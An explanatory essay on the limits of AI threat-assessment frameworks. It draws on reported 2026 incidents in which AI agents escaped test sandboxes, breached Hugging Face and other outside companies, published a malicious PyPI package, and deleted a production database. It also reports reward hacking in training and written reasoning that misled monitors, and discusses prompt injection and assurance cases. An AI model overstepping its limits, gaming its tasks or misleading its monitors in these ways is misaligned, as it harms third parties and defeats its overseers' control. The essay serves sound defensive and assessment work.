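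A day later agents were leaving messages again, and by 9 July one of them had used another unknown flaw to reach the internet. Several agents inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test. They found users' login credentials already exposed on the internet and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 workers in its production dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours they went from a single worker to administrator access across several clusters of machines.

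Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted detection system and describes how the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face went public on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, after a separate alert.

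According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), the agents reached five customer datasets that appeared to relate to benchmarks, internal credentials, and a database. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software changes that had shipped to users. The agents also misused an account at a company OpenAI doesn't name, and an application that a customer ran on the cloud service Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

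OpenAI traces the behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. This 22% of the test accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. Training had also rewarded the wrong habits. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden piece of software found a way to copy the original instead and got full credit. OpenAI's later review found that agents probed their surroundings more and more during one of the research model's training runs.

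Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

### The breach as an ATT&CK chart

Most of what the agents did would be familiar to anyone who uses ATT&CK. The table matches the main steps to its tactics.

| What the agents did | ATT&CK tactic | Fit |
|---|---|---|
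| Left messages for one another in the package service | Command and Control | Poor: no attacker was giving commands |
| Took administrator control of the service | Privilege Escalation | Good |
| Used an unknown flaw to reach the internet | Initial Access, in reverse | Poor: the agents broke out, not in |
| Searched public material for exposed credentials | Reconnaissance | Good |
| Ran code on Hugging Face's systems | Initial Access; Execution | Good |
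| Sent further commands to those systems | Command and Control | Good, though an agent sent them |
| Spread to other clusters as administrator | Privilege Escalation; Lateral Movement | Good |
| Copied private data and code | Collection; Exfiltration | Good |

For Hugging Face, this was close to an ordinary intrusion. An outsider entered with stolen credentials, and the defenders could detect and expel it without knowing that it was looking for the answers to a test, so assuming an adversary did them little harm.

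It fits OpenAI's side of the breach much less well. Both poor matches are steps that agents took inside OpenAI's environment, where they started with a credential the company had given them. The original message board didn't require exploiting a flaw, because the agents used that credential to write to a service they had permission to use. An assessor looking for an intruder's point of entry would not have found one.

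It is also harder to decide which systems need most protection. Assessors usually do this by asking what an attacker would want, such as money or trade secrets, and they would hardly have picked out Hugging Face that way. Knowledge of past attackers is less useful too, because a new model may behave quite differently from the last one.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three break-ins by the company's Claude models. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in records that its first search had missed. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did,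 because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that had built the exercises. The prompts also did not limit where Claude could look.

- Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's database.
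- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after failing to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic concluded that the first three incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software around a model.) On this view, Claude attacked real companies because it reasonably believed they were part of the exercise.

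By September Anthropic had changed its position. Its alignment assessment identifies two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, meaning that Claude interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The other is recklessness in pursuit of a task. The strongest evidence comes from a test of Mythos 5, in which researchers showed each result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified about 1% as such in its written reasoning.

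The researchers also replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI attack, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have made more difference. Telling the model outright that the server was live on the public internet stopped that route to the attack every time, but in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

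These replays are edited versions of one incident, and AI graders classified most of the results, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Anthropic looked for a root cause in its training and didn't find a single one. It still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. These two conclusions are compatible, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes the company blaming "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues".

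### Would full coverage have prompted the right precautions?

If an assessor had gone through every technique in ATT&CK and ATLAS for OpenAI's test environment in the spring of 2026, it would probably have helped. Many of the agents' workloads shared one credential for the package service, a weakness that an assessor could well have questioned when working through the techniques for abusing accounts.

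But OpenAI had already considered the main threat. It reports that its controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and the use of prohibited destinations, and that they reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. It misjudged how hard the agents would try to get past those controls. An outside attacker can't easily reach an internal package service, so an assessor who has an outsider in mind will rate an attack on it as unlikely. An agent with an impossible task, plenty of time and few other tools is much more likely to attack it.

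The number of attempts matters as well, as Microsoft's guidance points out for rare failures in a worldwide product. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs, of which six led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. (Not every run had an open connection, so the rate among those that did was presumably higher.)

Both catalogues list attacks, and an impossible task isn't an attack, so neither would have led an assessor to ask what the agent will do if it can't complete its task. Yet impossible tasks drove much of the activity at OpenAI, and two of Anthropic's incidents began when Claude couldn't reach its intended target. Before these incidents, Anthropic's own testing had also never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

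Better detection coverage might not have changed much either. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The responders correctly identified the source but let the run continue, perhaps because signs of hacking are easy to dismiss when they come from a hacking test.

The email assistant has the same blind spot. Its two-model design assumes that the danger comes from strangers, so it keeps their text away from the model that can send mail. Suppose the user asks for a signed contract and the sending model can't find it in the documents it may search. If the mail tool can also open colleagues' mailboxes, the model might look there, with no stranger involved. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports a worse incident in May at PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses. An agent on a routine task ran into mismatched credentials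 and responded by deleting an entire production database and its backups.

### Rogue agents, insiders and open connections

There is a good case that none of this required a new framework. OWASP's list for agents has had an entry called Rogue Agents since December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face breach. It covers agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). Its concerns included "behavioral misalignment", according to TechTarget. An agent that misbehaves on its own was therefore not a new threat to an assessor who used these documents, though it would have been to one who relied only on a catalogue of adversaries.

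Still, a busy assessor might well have written "Tests run in a sandbox without internet access" beside Rogue Agents. At Anthropic that would have been false, though the company believed it and said so in the prompts. At OpenAI it would have been true of direct access but not of the route through the package service. The row would have looked complete in both cases. Neither company had taken the precaution of having somebody try to get out of the sandbox before the agents did. Anthropic now says that checking every path to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped.

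Insider-threat practice is older than any of the AI lists, and NIST and CISA both have frameworks for it. An insider already has legitimate access, so these frameworks don't have to start with a break-in. Limiting each employee's access and recording what they do with it works for agents too. Other measures, such as background checks and the threat of dismissal, only work on people. Agents may also work in large groups that never tire and share every password they steal, which dishonest employees rarely do. David Soto, the security chief at Trellix, told IT Brew that the existing policies need rewriting for agents and called the government's efforts so far "barely starting".

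The sceptics' argument that ordinary controls are enough is strongest for misconfiguration. Anthropic's models got out through an open connection and into their victims' systems with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, all of which ordinary controls address. The argument is weaker for OpenAI, whose agents used several previously unknown flaws, and it fails for a third case. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested advanced agents and recorded unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. Investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms for the model involved, Mythos 5. Removing that access would have protected outsiders, but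 it would also have cancelled that part of the test.

### The October guidance

When these incidents happened, there was little advice on handling them. Gruetzemacher (2026) had written in May that very little work addressed what to do once an AI system operates outside human control. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, similarly thinks that SP 800-61, NIST's standard guide to incident response, doesn't adequately address uncontrollable behaviour by AI.

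On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices. Its full title refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI (MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test sandboxes.

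The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that ensure human oversight. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* goes through the practices, which fall into five stages:

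- **Prepare:** Give agents as little access as possible, use each environment only once, and expect agents to find misconfigurations often.
- **Detect:** Monitor the model, its harness, the host machine and the network, and attack the monitors to see whether they hold up.
- **Respond:** Shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence.
- **Recover:** Restart only after checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident.
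- **Report:** Tell affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

Following the agencies' advice would have changed several decisions at OpenAI. The alert on 27 June would have been a reason to pause the agents. Before restarting them on 7 July, OpenAI would have had to verify its containment as well as block the flaws it knew about. The agents escaped again within two days of the restart. However, the agencies wrote their advice after reading about such cases, so it was bound to fit them.

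The advice to attack the monitors is well founded. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated.

### Is the guidance too narrow?

An objection in TechRadar is that the definition leaves out actions caused by prompt injection or by a backdoor in the model. It does, because "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. If a stranger's hidden text makes the email assistant forward a password reset, the company has had a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident.

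The exclusion is a reasonable way to sort causes, since other guidance already covers attacks on AI systems. NIST has planned separate work on attacks and on malfunctions, and may divide the next edition of SP 800-61 in the same way. But responders seldom know the cause at first. On the morning after the password reset leaves the mailbox, nobody can tell whether a stranger planted an instruction or the assistant misjudged its task. The company has to cut off the assistant's access and save the logs in either case, so it would be a mistake to wait until it knows the cause. Some incidents may never fit clearly into either category. OpenAI's agents strayed partly because of notes that other agents had left, and an investigator would have to decide whether such a note counts as an adversarial source.

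The agencies ask operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. The complaint that the agencies neglect outside victims is therefore only partly right. But the practices are for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and possibly for those that deploy them, and they include no advice on how a company in Hugging Face's position could defend itself.

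The victim may also wait a long time for the information. According to TechRadar, OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach of its Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the break-ins. The TechRadar article therefore recommends that potential victims keep their own records of which accounts and access tokens did what, and store them where no agent can alter them. Mitiga may well profit from such advice, but the Hugging Face case supports it, since the company's own records revealed the intrusion at least four days before OpenAI connected it to its agents.

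## How can an assessment use frameworks without claiming to be complete?

A security board that reads "all ten OWASP risks addressed" may conclude that the email assistant has no other serious risks. The analyst can most easily prevent this by writing down what the table leaves out. Analysts can also look for threats without starting from a list of attacks, and engineers can change the design so that security depends less on finding every threat.

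### Stating the limits

For the email assistant, an honest statement might read:

> We assessed version 3.2 of the assistant, as drawn on 1 December 2026, against OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications and ATLAS release 2026.07. We left out poisoned training data because only the supplier can inspect it, and the phone app because we ran out of time. One finding, that there is no log of which text led to which action, matched no entry on either list. We assumed that outside text never reaches the sending model, and an engineer tested this on 30 November. We will reopen the assessment if the assistant gains a tool, if the supplier changes the model, or if either list gains an entry that applies to email.

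The reasons for the exclusions matter because they affect what the company does next. It can ask its supplier about the training data, but nobody has examined the phone app, so the board may want to delay that part of the launch. The version numbers matter because ATLAS changes quickly. The board might never have learned about the missing log if the analyst had stopped after filling in OWASP's ten rows.

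Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, assumes that people will never fully understand the AI agents they use, and sets six conditions for accepting partial understanding. The assessor must limit the scope and state the assumptions, provide evidence that others can inspect, name who is responsible, and keep the remaining unknowns visible. People must also be able to act on the assessment, and somebody must keep it up to date.

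To test the last condition, Dykstra proposes measuring invalidation latency, roughly how long an assessment stays in use after one of its assumptions has failed. If an engineer lets the mail tool open shared mailboxes on 3 March and the analyst hears about it on 2 April, the latency is 30 days.

Statements of limits are easy to write badly. "No assessment can identify every threat" applies to every assessment, so readers learn nothing about the one they are reading. A stated assumption can be false, as when Anthropic stated in its prompts that Claude had no internet access, but it did. An assessor who is mainly worried about blame could also exclude the parts of the system most likely to fail.

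Even a careful statement of what an assessment excludes can list only the gaps its writer knows about. Researchers described indirect prompt injection in February 2023, so an analyst writing a month earlier would probably not have known to list it.

### Starting from what an attacker could reach

In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid propose a method that starts from assets, the things worth protecting. They define eight types of asset for AI systems: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (the settings for a model's design and training), and the criteria and results of validation or monitoring.

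In the first phase, the analyst works out which of nine capabilities an attacker could have over each asset. Four are ways of reading the asset: inspecting all of it, inspecting part of it, inferring its contents, or only observing when the system uses it. Another four are ways of writing to it: changing it freely, changing it within limits, influencing it indirectly, and contributing to it (adding data without being able to read the rest). The ninth is withholding the asset from the people who need it.

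"Contribute" describes the email assistant's main weakness very well. Anyone who knows the user's address can add text to the model's input and so influence its output, which includes requests to the mail tool. An analyst could have recorded this before anyone had demonstrated an attack that used it.

In the second phase, the analyst breaks known attacks down into the capabilities they need. One of the paper's examples is a backdoor in a program that blocks offensive advertisements. The attacker adds harmless pictures with a hidden pattern to the training data, so that the program learns to treat the pattern as a sign of a harmless picture. The attacker then puts the same pattern on an offensive advertisement. To do this, the attacker must be able both to contribute to the training data and to make limited changes to the inputs. An attacker who can't buy advertising space can't meet the second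 requirement, so the attack fails.

When MITRE publishes a new technique, the analyst can compare its requirements with the notes from the first phase instead of reviewing the whole product again.

The second phase still depends on a list of known attacks. An analyst who reported only the matches would miss the same new attacks as everyone else, so the notes from the first phase belong in the assessment too. For example, the board should know that strangers can contribute to the prompt, even if no known attack uses this.

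The paper's list of eight asset types is also incomplete, as its own second example shows. In that example, an agent that writes Rust programs has assets that include credentials for a private package registry and access to a command line, and neither belongs to any of the eight types. The attack in the example, in which the agent downloads a malicious package with the same name as an internal one, was already well known. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report no experiment comparing their method with others, so it isn't clear whether analysts who use it find more threats.

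In this method, the analyst justifies any trust in the supplier of an external component, for instance by citing the supplier's reputation or the number of people who use the component. Popularity is weak evidence, since LiteLLM was widely used and some of its users still downloaded backdoored versions.

The method also considers only adversaries. An analyst can correct this by asking what the model itself could read or change if it pursued its task by any available means. For OpenAI's test environment, the answer would have included writing to the package service that all the agents shared.

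### Combining three kinds of framework

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend using their method alongside existing frameworks. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also recommends combining three approaches, because each has a weakness that another can expose. The last column of the table applies these approaches to the email assistant.

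| Approach | What it goes through | Main weakness | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional, such as the NIST AI RMF | Activities an organisation must perform | It is hard to tell which threats the activities cover | Nobody has the authority to switch off the assistant at night |
| Lifecycle | Stages from development to operation | It can omit work that belongs to no single stage, such as security against insiders | The assistant's memory of a former employee's mail is still searchable |
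| Threat-based, such as ATLAS | Attackers' methods | It ignores harm without an attacker | A stranger's email can contain hidden instructions |

The think tank applied two of the three approaches, functional and lifecycle, to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. It found that the commitments contained little about pre-release reviews that depend on the results of a risk assessment, or about monitoring and incident response after release. These findings are useful, but a careful reader might have noticed the same gaps without a framework.

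A lifecycle approach could also have helped before the incidents of 2026. Testing is a stage in a model's lifecycle, so an assessor who went through every stage would have had to consider what might go wrong during a test.

The combination will still miss any threat that all three approaches miss, and such gaps are more likely because the frameworks share sources. Three completed tables also look more thorough than one, so the board may be more inclined to believe that nothing is missing.

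### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Some designs offer protection even against attacks that nobody has listed. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) follows the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models, so its design patterns restrict which tasks an agent can perform.

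The two-model version of the email assistant follows this principle because the model that reads strangers' mail can pass only a short form to the model that sends messages. If the form holds one date in the next year and a starting time on the quarter-hour, there are 365 × 96 = 35,040 ways to fill it in, and none of them is an instruction to forward a password, so the analyst doesn't need to predict how a stranger might word an attack. The analyst would need to if the form also had a 200-character field for notes, because that field could hold such an instruction.

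The analyst now has to show that the form is the *only* route from the stranger's text to the mail tool. People overlook routes as well as attacks, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak and OpenAI with its package service. But this claim is easier to check, because the company's engineers can inspect the system's routes, while attackers can keep inventing new wordings.

It is also easier to test. The company can replace the reading model with a small program that submits whatever the tester wants, then check whether anything except a date and time gets through, so the tester doesn't have to fool a model first. The result should stay valid when the supplier updates the reading model, because the test already assumes that an attacker completely controls that model.

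Several limits are better than one, provided that they don't all fail together. In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One began its detonation process. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, this bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the aircraft's break-up made two more ineffective, so only a low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

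If four safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all four will fail together one time in 10,000. But if an event that disables all four happens one time in 100, they will fail together at least that often. In the email assistant, the controller both checks the form and asks the user to confirm new recipients. One bug in the controller could disable both safeguards, so the board shouldn't count them as independent.

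### Arguing for a safety claim

An assurance case states a claim about safety and the evidence and reasoning behind it, so that others can look for mistakes. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the usual parts. The table gives an example of each for the email assistant.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Text in an outside email cannot make the assistant send a message to an address that the user hasn't approved |
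| Evidence | Testers controlled the reader for three days and got nothing except dates and times past the controller |
| Argument | The reader can reach the mail tool only through the controller, so whatever the controller rejects never arrives |
| Side claim | The diagram shows every connection the reader has |
| Defeater (a reason for doubt) | Employees paste strangers' emails into shared documents, which the sending model can read |

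The last row is the most valuable. The testers' result is sound, but it doesn't apply to text that gets in through a shared document. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim as unsupported if an "exploratory" doubt about it survives investigation, and as false if an "exact" doubt does. In the example, the claim is unsupported until somebody finds out whether the controller recognises pasted text. If a tester plants an instruction in a shared document and the assistant sends the message, the claim is false.

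Assurance cases have a long history in conventional safety engineering, but *Assurance 2.0* (2020) reports that they were "floundering" when engineers applied them to security and to autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Its remedy includes having assessors search systematically for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and record them in the case. This search works only if someone wants to find defeaters. An analyst who wrote the argument, and whose manager wants to launch the system, may record a few minor doubts and resolve them all.

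*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a way to score doubts, called a "Baconian probability", which gives the number resolved beside the number raised. As with framework coverage, the result depends on who wrote the list. An analyst who raised twelve doubts and resolved eleven would report 11|12, while one who thought of only three and resolved them all would report 3|3, which looks better but probably reflects a worse assessment. The method also allows an assessor to accept a doubt without resolving it, so the board should ask who accepted it and why.

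Agents create a further difficulty because, as Dykstra points out, a system may change while people are analysing it and may carry out part of the analysis itself. If the email assistant wrote the summary of its own test results, the board would need to see the original logs.

A framework mapping can be part of an assurance case. It supports a modest claim such as this one:

> For version 3.2 of the assistant, two analysts considered each of the ten risks on OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications. They judged that nine apply and named at least one control for each. They excluded the tenth for the reason given.

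A reviewer can check every part of that by reading the table. The same table doesn't support this claim:

> The assistant is secure against all significant threats to AI systems.

The claim that the system is secure would be true only if OWASP's list contained every significant threat and every control worked. The mapping doesn't establish even that the system is secure against the nine risks that apply, because somebody still has to test the controls. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence that could help into several kinds, including behavioural tests, benchmark comparisons, formal proofs and records from real operation. The mapping mostly shows the board where it needs such evidence.

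Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose a much stricter standard, under which developers of high-risk AI would have to show that each kind of risk was below a threshold set by a regulator. Their illustrative threshold for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. They note that it isn't enough to show that some risks have been addressed to some extent. A completed OWASP table shows little more than that. But a developer can show that it meets a numerical threshold only if there is a credible way to calculate the risk.

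### Estimating the chance of something new

In *On AI Security*, Schneier (2026) recommends a report whose summary warns that there is no "security meter" for AI. However, an old formula can be used to estimate something narrower, the probability that the next incident will be of a type that hasn't occurred before.

The formula comes from Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, who credits Alan Turing with suggesting it. Good imagined drawing animals at random from a population. If N is the number of animals drawn and n₁ is the number of species seen exactly once, then

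chance that the next animal belongs to a new species ≈ n₁ / N.

Suppose a company has recorded 200 incidents, and 12 types of incident have occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 12/200, or 6%. The company would then expect to wait about 17 incidents for a new type.

This works because an incident whose type appears only once in the record would have been new even if it had come last. That is true of 12 of the 200 recorded incidents, or 6%.

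The algebra gives nearly the same result. If a type has probability p, the chance that it hasn't occurred in N incidents but occurs in the next is p(1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that it has occurred exactly once in N incidents is Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. Dividing the second expression by N gives p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, which is almost equal to the first when p is small. Summing over all types gives Good's formula, which doesn't require knowing how many types there are.

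With only 200 incidents, the estimate is very uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that holds for any random sample. At 95% confidence, the error is at most 1/N + 2.42√(ln 80 / N), which is about 36 percentage points for N = 200. The true chance could therefore be anywhere from zero to 42%. The error will usually be much smaller than this limit, but guaranteeing a margin of one percentage point would take more than 250,000 incidents.

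*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the formula to fuzzing, in which one program feeds generated inputs to another to find faults. A fuzzer can easily produce millions of inputs, so sample size is much less of a problem. In tests on six open-source programs, totalling more than eight months of fuzzing, the estimates improved as the number of inputs grew.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt the idea to AI agents. Developers who check the estimate after every test and stop as soon as it looks good may be stopping on a lucky result. To address this, the paper imagines a gambler who bets before each test that it won't reveal a new type of failure. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to make money while the chance of a new type is above, say, 10%. In that case, the gambler has at most a 5%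 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however many tests are run. So when the gambler has $20, the developer can stop testing and conclude that the chance of a new type is below 10%.

They tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 types. In repeated simulations, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new type of failure was below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, which also depends on how finely the developer divides failures into types.

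### Why attackers break the formula

Good's formula assumes random draws from an unchanging population. That assumption may be reasonable for honest users doing ordinary work with one version of an assistant, but it describes attackers poorly, because they can read the published lists and deliberately try something else.

Attackers also imitate one another. If each of the 12 attack types that have occurred only once attracts a single imitator, the company will have 212 incidents and no type that has occurred only once. The estimated chance of a new type will then fall from 6% to zero, even though attackers are no less able to invent one.

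Many fuzzers adapt too, concentrating on inputs similar to those that revealed something new. Böhme found that the estimates still held up, and explains that a fuzzer's behaviour changes less and less as a test goes on. There is no reason to expect this of attackers, who may suddenly become more inventive when a new model or tool comes out.

Changes to the assistant cause a similar difficulty. If the company gives it access to a calendar, the 200 old incidents contain no information about attacks through calendar invitations. Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the probability of a new failure can change arbitrarily from one test to the next. They can correct for a difference between test tasks and real ones, but only if the developer knows what the difference is. The developer may not know how future attacks will differ from the tests, because attackers don't disclose their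 plans.

The formula also can't account for incidents that nobody detects. Böhme compares this to a net that doesn't catch species smaller than its mesh.

Finally, the formula ignores how harmful a new type of failure would be. A 6% chance of an unfamiliar formatting error is a minor concern, while a 0.1% chance of losing every client's files might justify cancelling the launch. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can bound the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

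A high estimate is therefore more informative than a low one. If a company estimates from its own records that one incident in five will be of a new type, it shouldn't present its list of threats as complete. If the estimate is close to zero, the company may have already seen most types of ordinary failure, but it has learned very little about attackers.

### Questions for the assessor

A reviewer with an hour to spare can learn a lot from a few questions:

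- Who chose the framework, and which version did you use?
- What did you leave out of the diagram, and why?
- Which findings matched no entry?
- If the model did everything a stranger told it to, what is the worst that could happen before somebody stopped it?
- What does the model do when it can't complete its task?
- Who has tried to get past the limits, for how long, and what did they find?
- Which doubts remain, and who accepted them?
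- What change would make this assessment out of date, and who would notice?

The eight questions can be criticized as another checklist, and they are no more complete than OWASP's ten risks. An analyst who knows them will prepare answers and may eventually copy those answers from one assessment to the next. Good intentions won't prevent these problems, as Stevens and colleagues found with compliance standards.

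The objection is largely right, but a reviewer can make copied answers less useful. The reviewer can pick a single answer, without warning, and ask to see the evidence. For example, if the analyst writes that testers spent three days attacking the controller, the reviewer can ask for their log. The reviewer can also change the questions after each incident that the existing ones did not cover.

The board can also ask an analyst who had no part in the assessment to spend one day looking for a serious threat that the assessment omits. If the analyst finds one, the assessment was incomplete and the board knows where to start improving it. If not, this shows only that one competent person couldn't find a gap in a day, but it is better evidence than another completed form.
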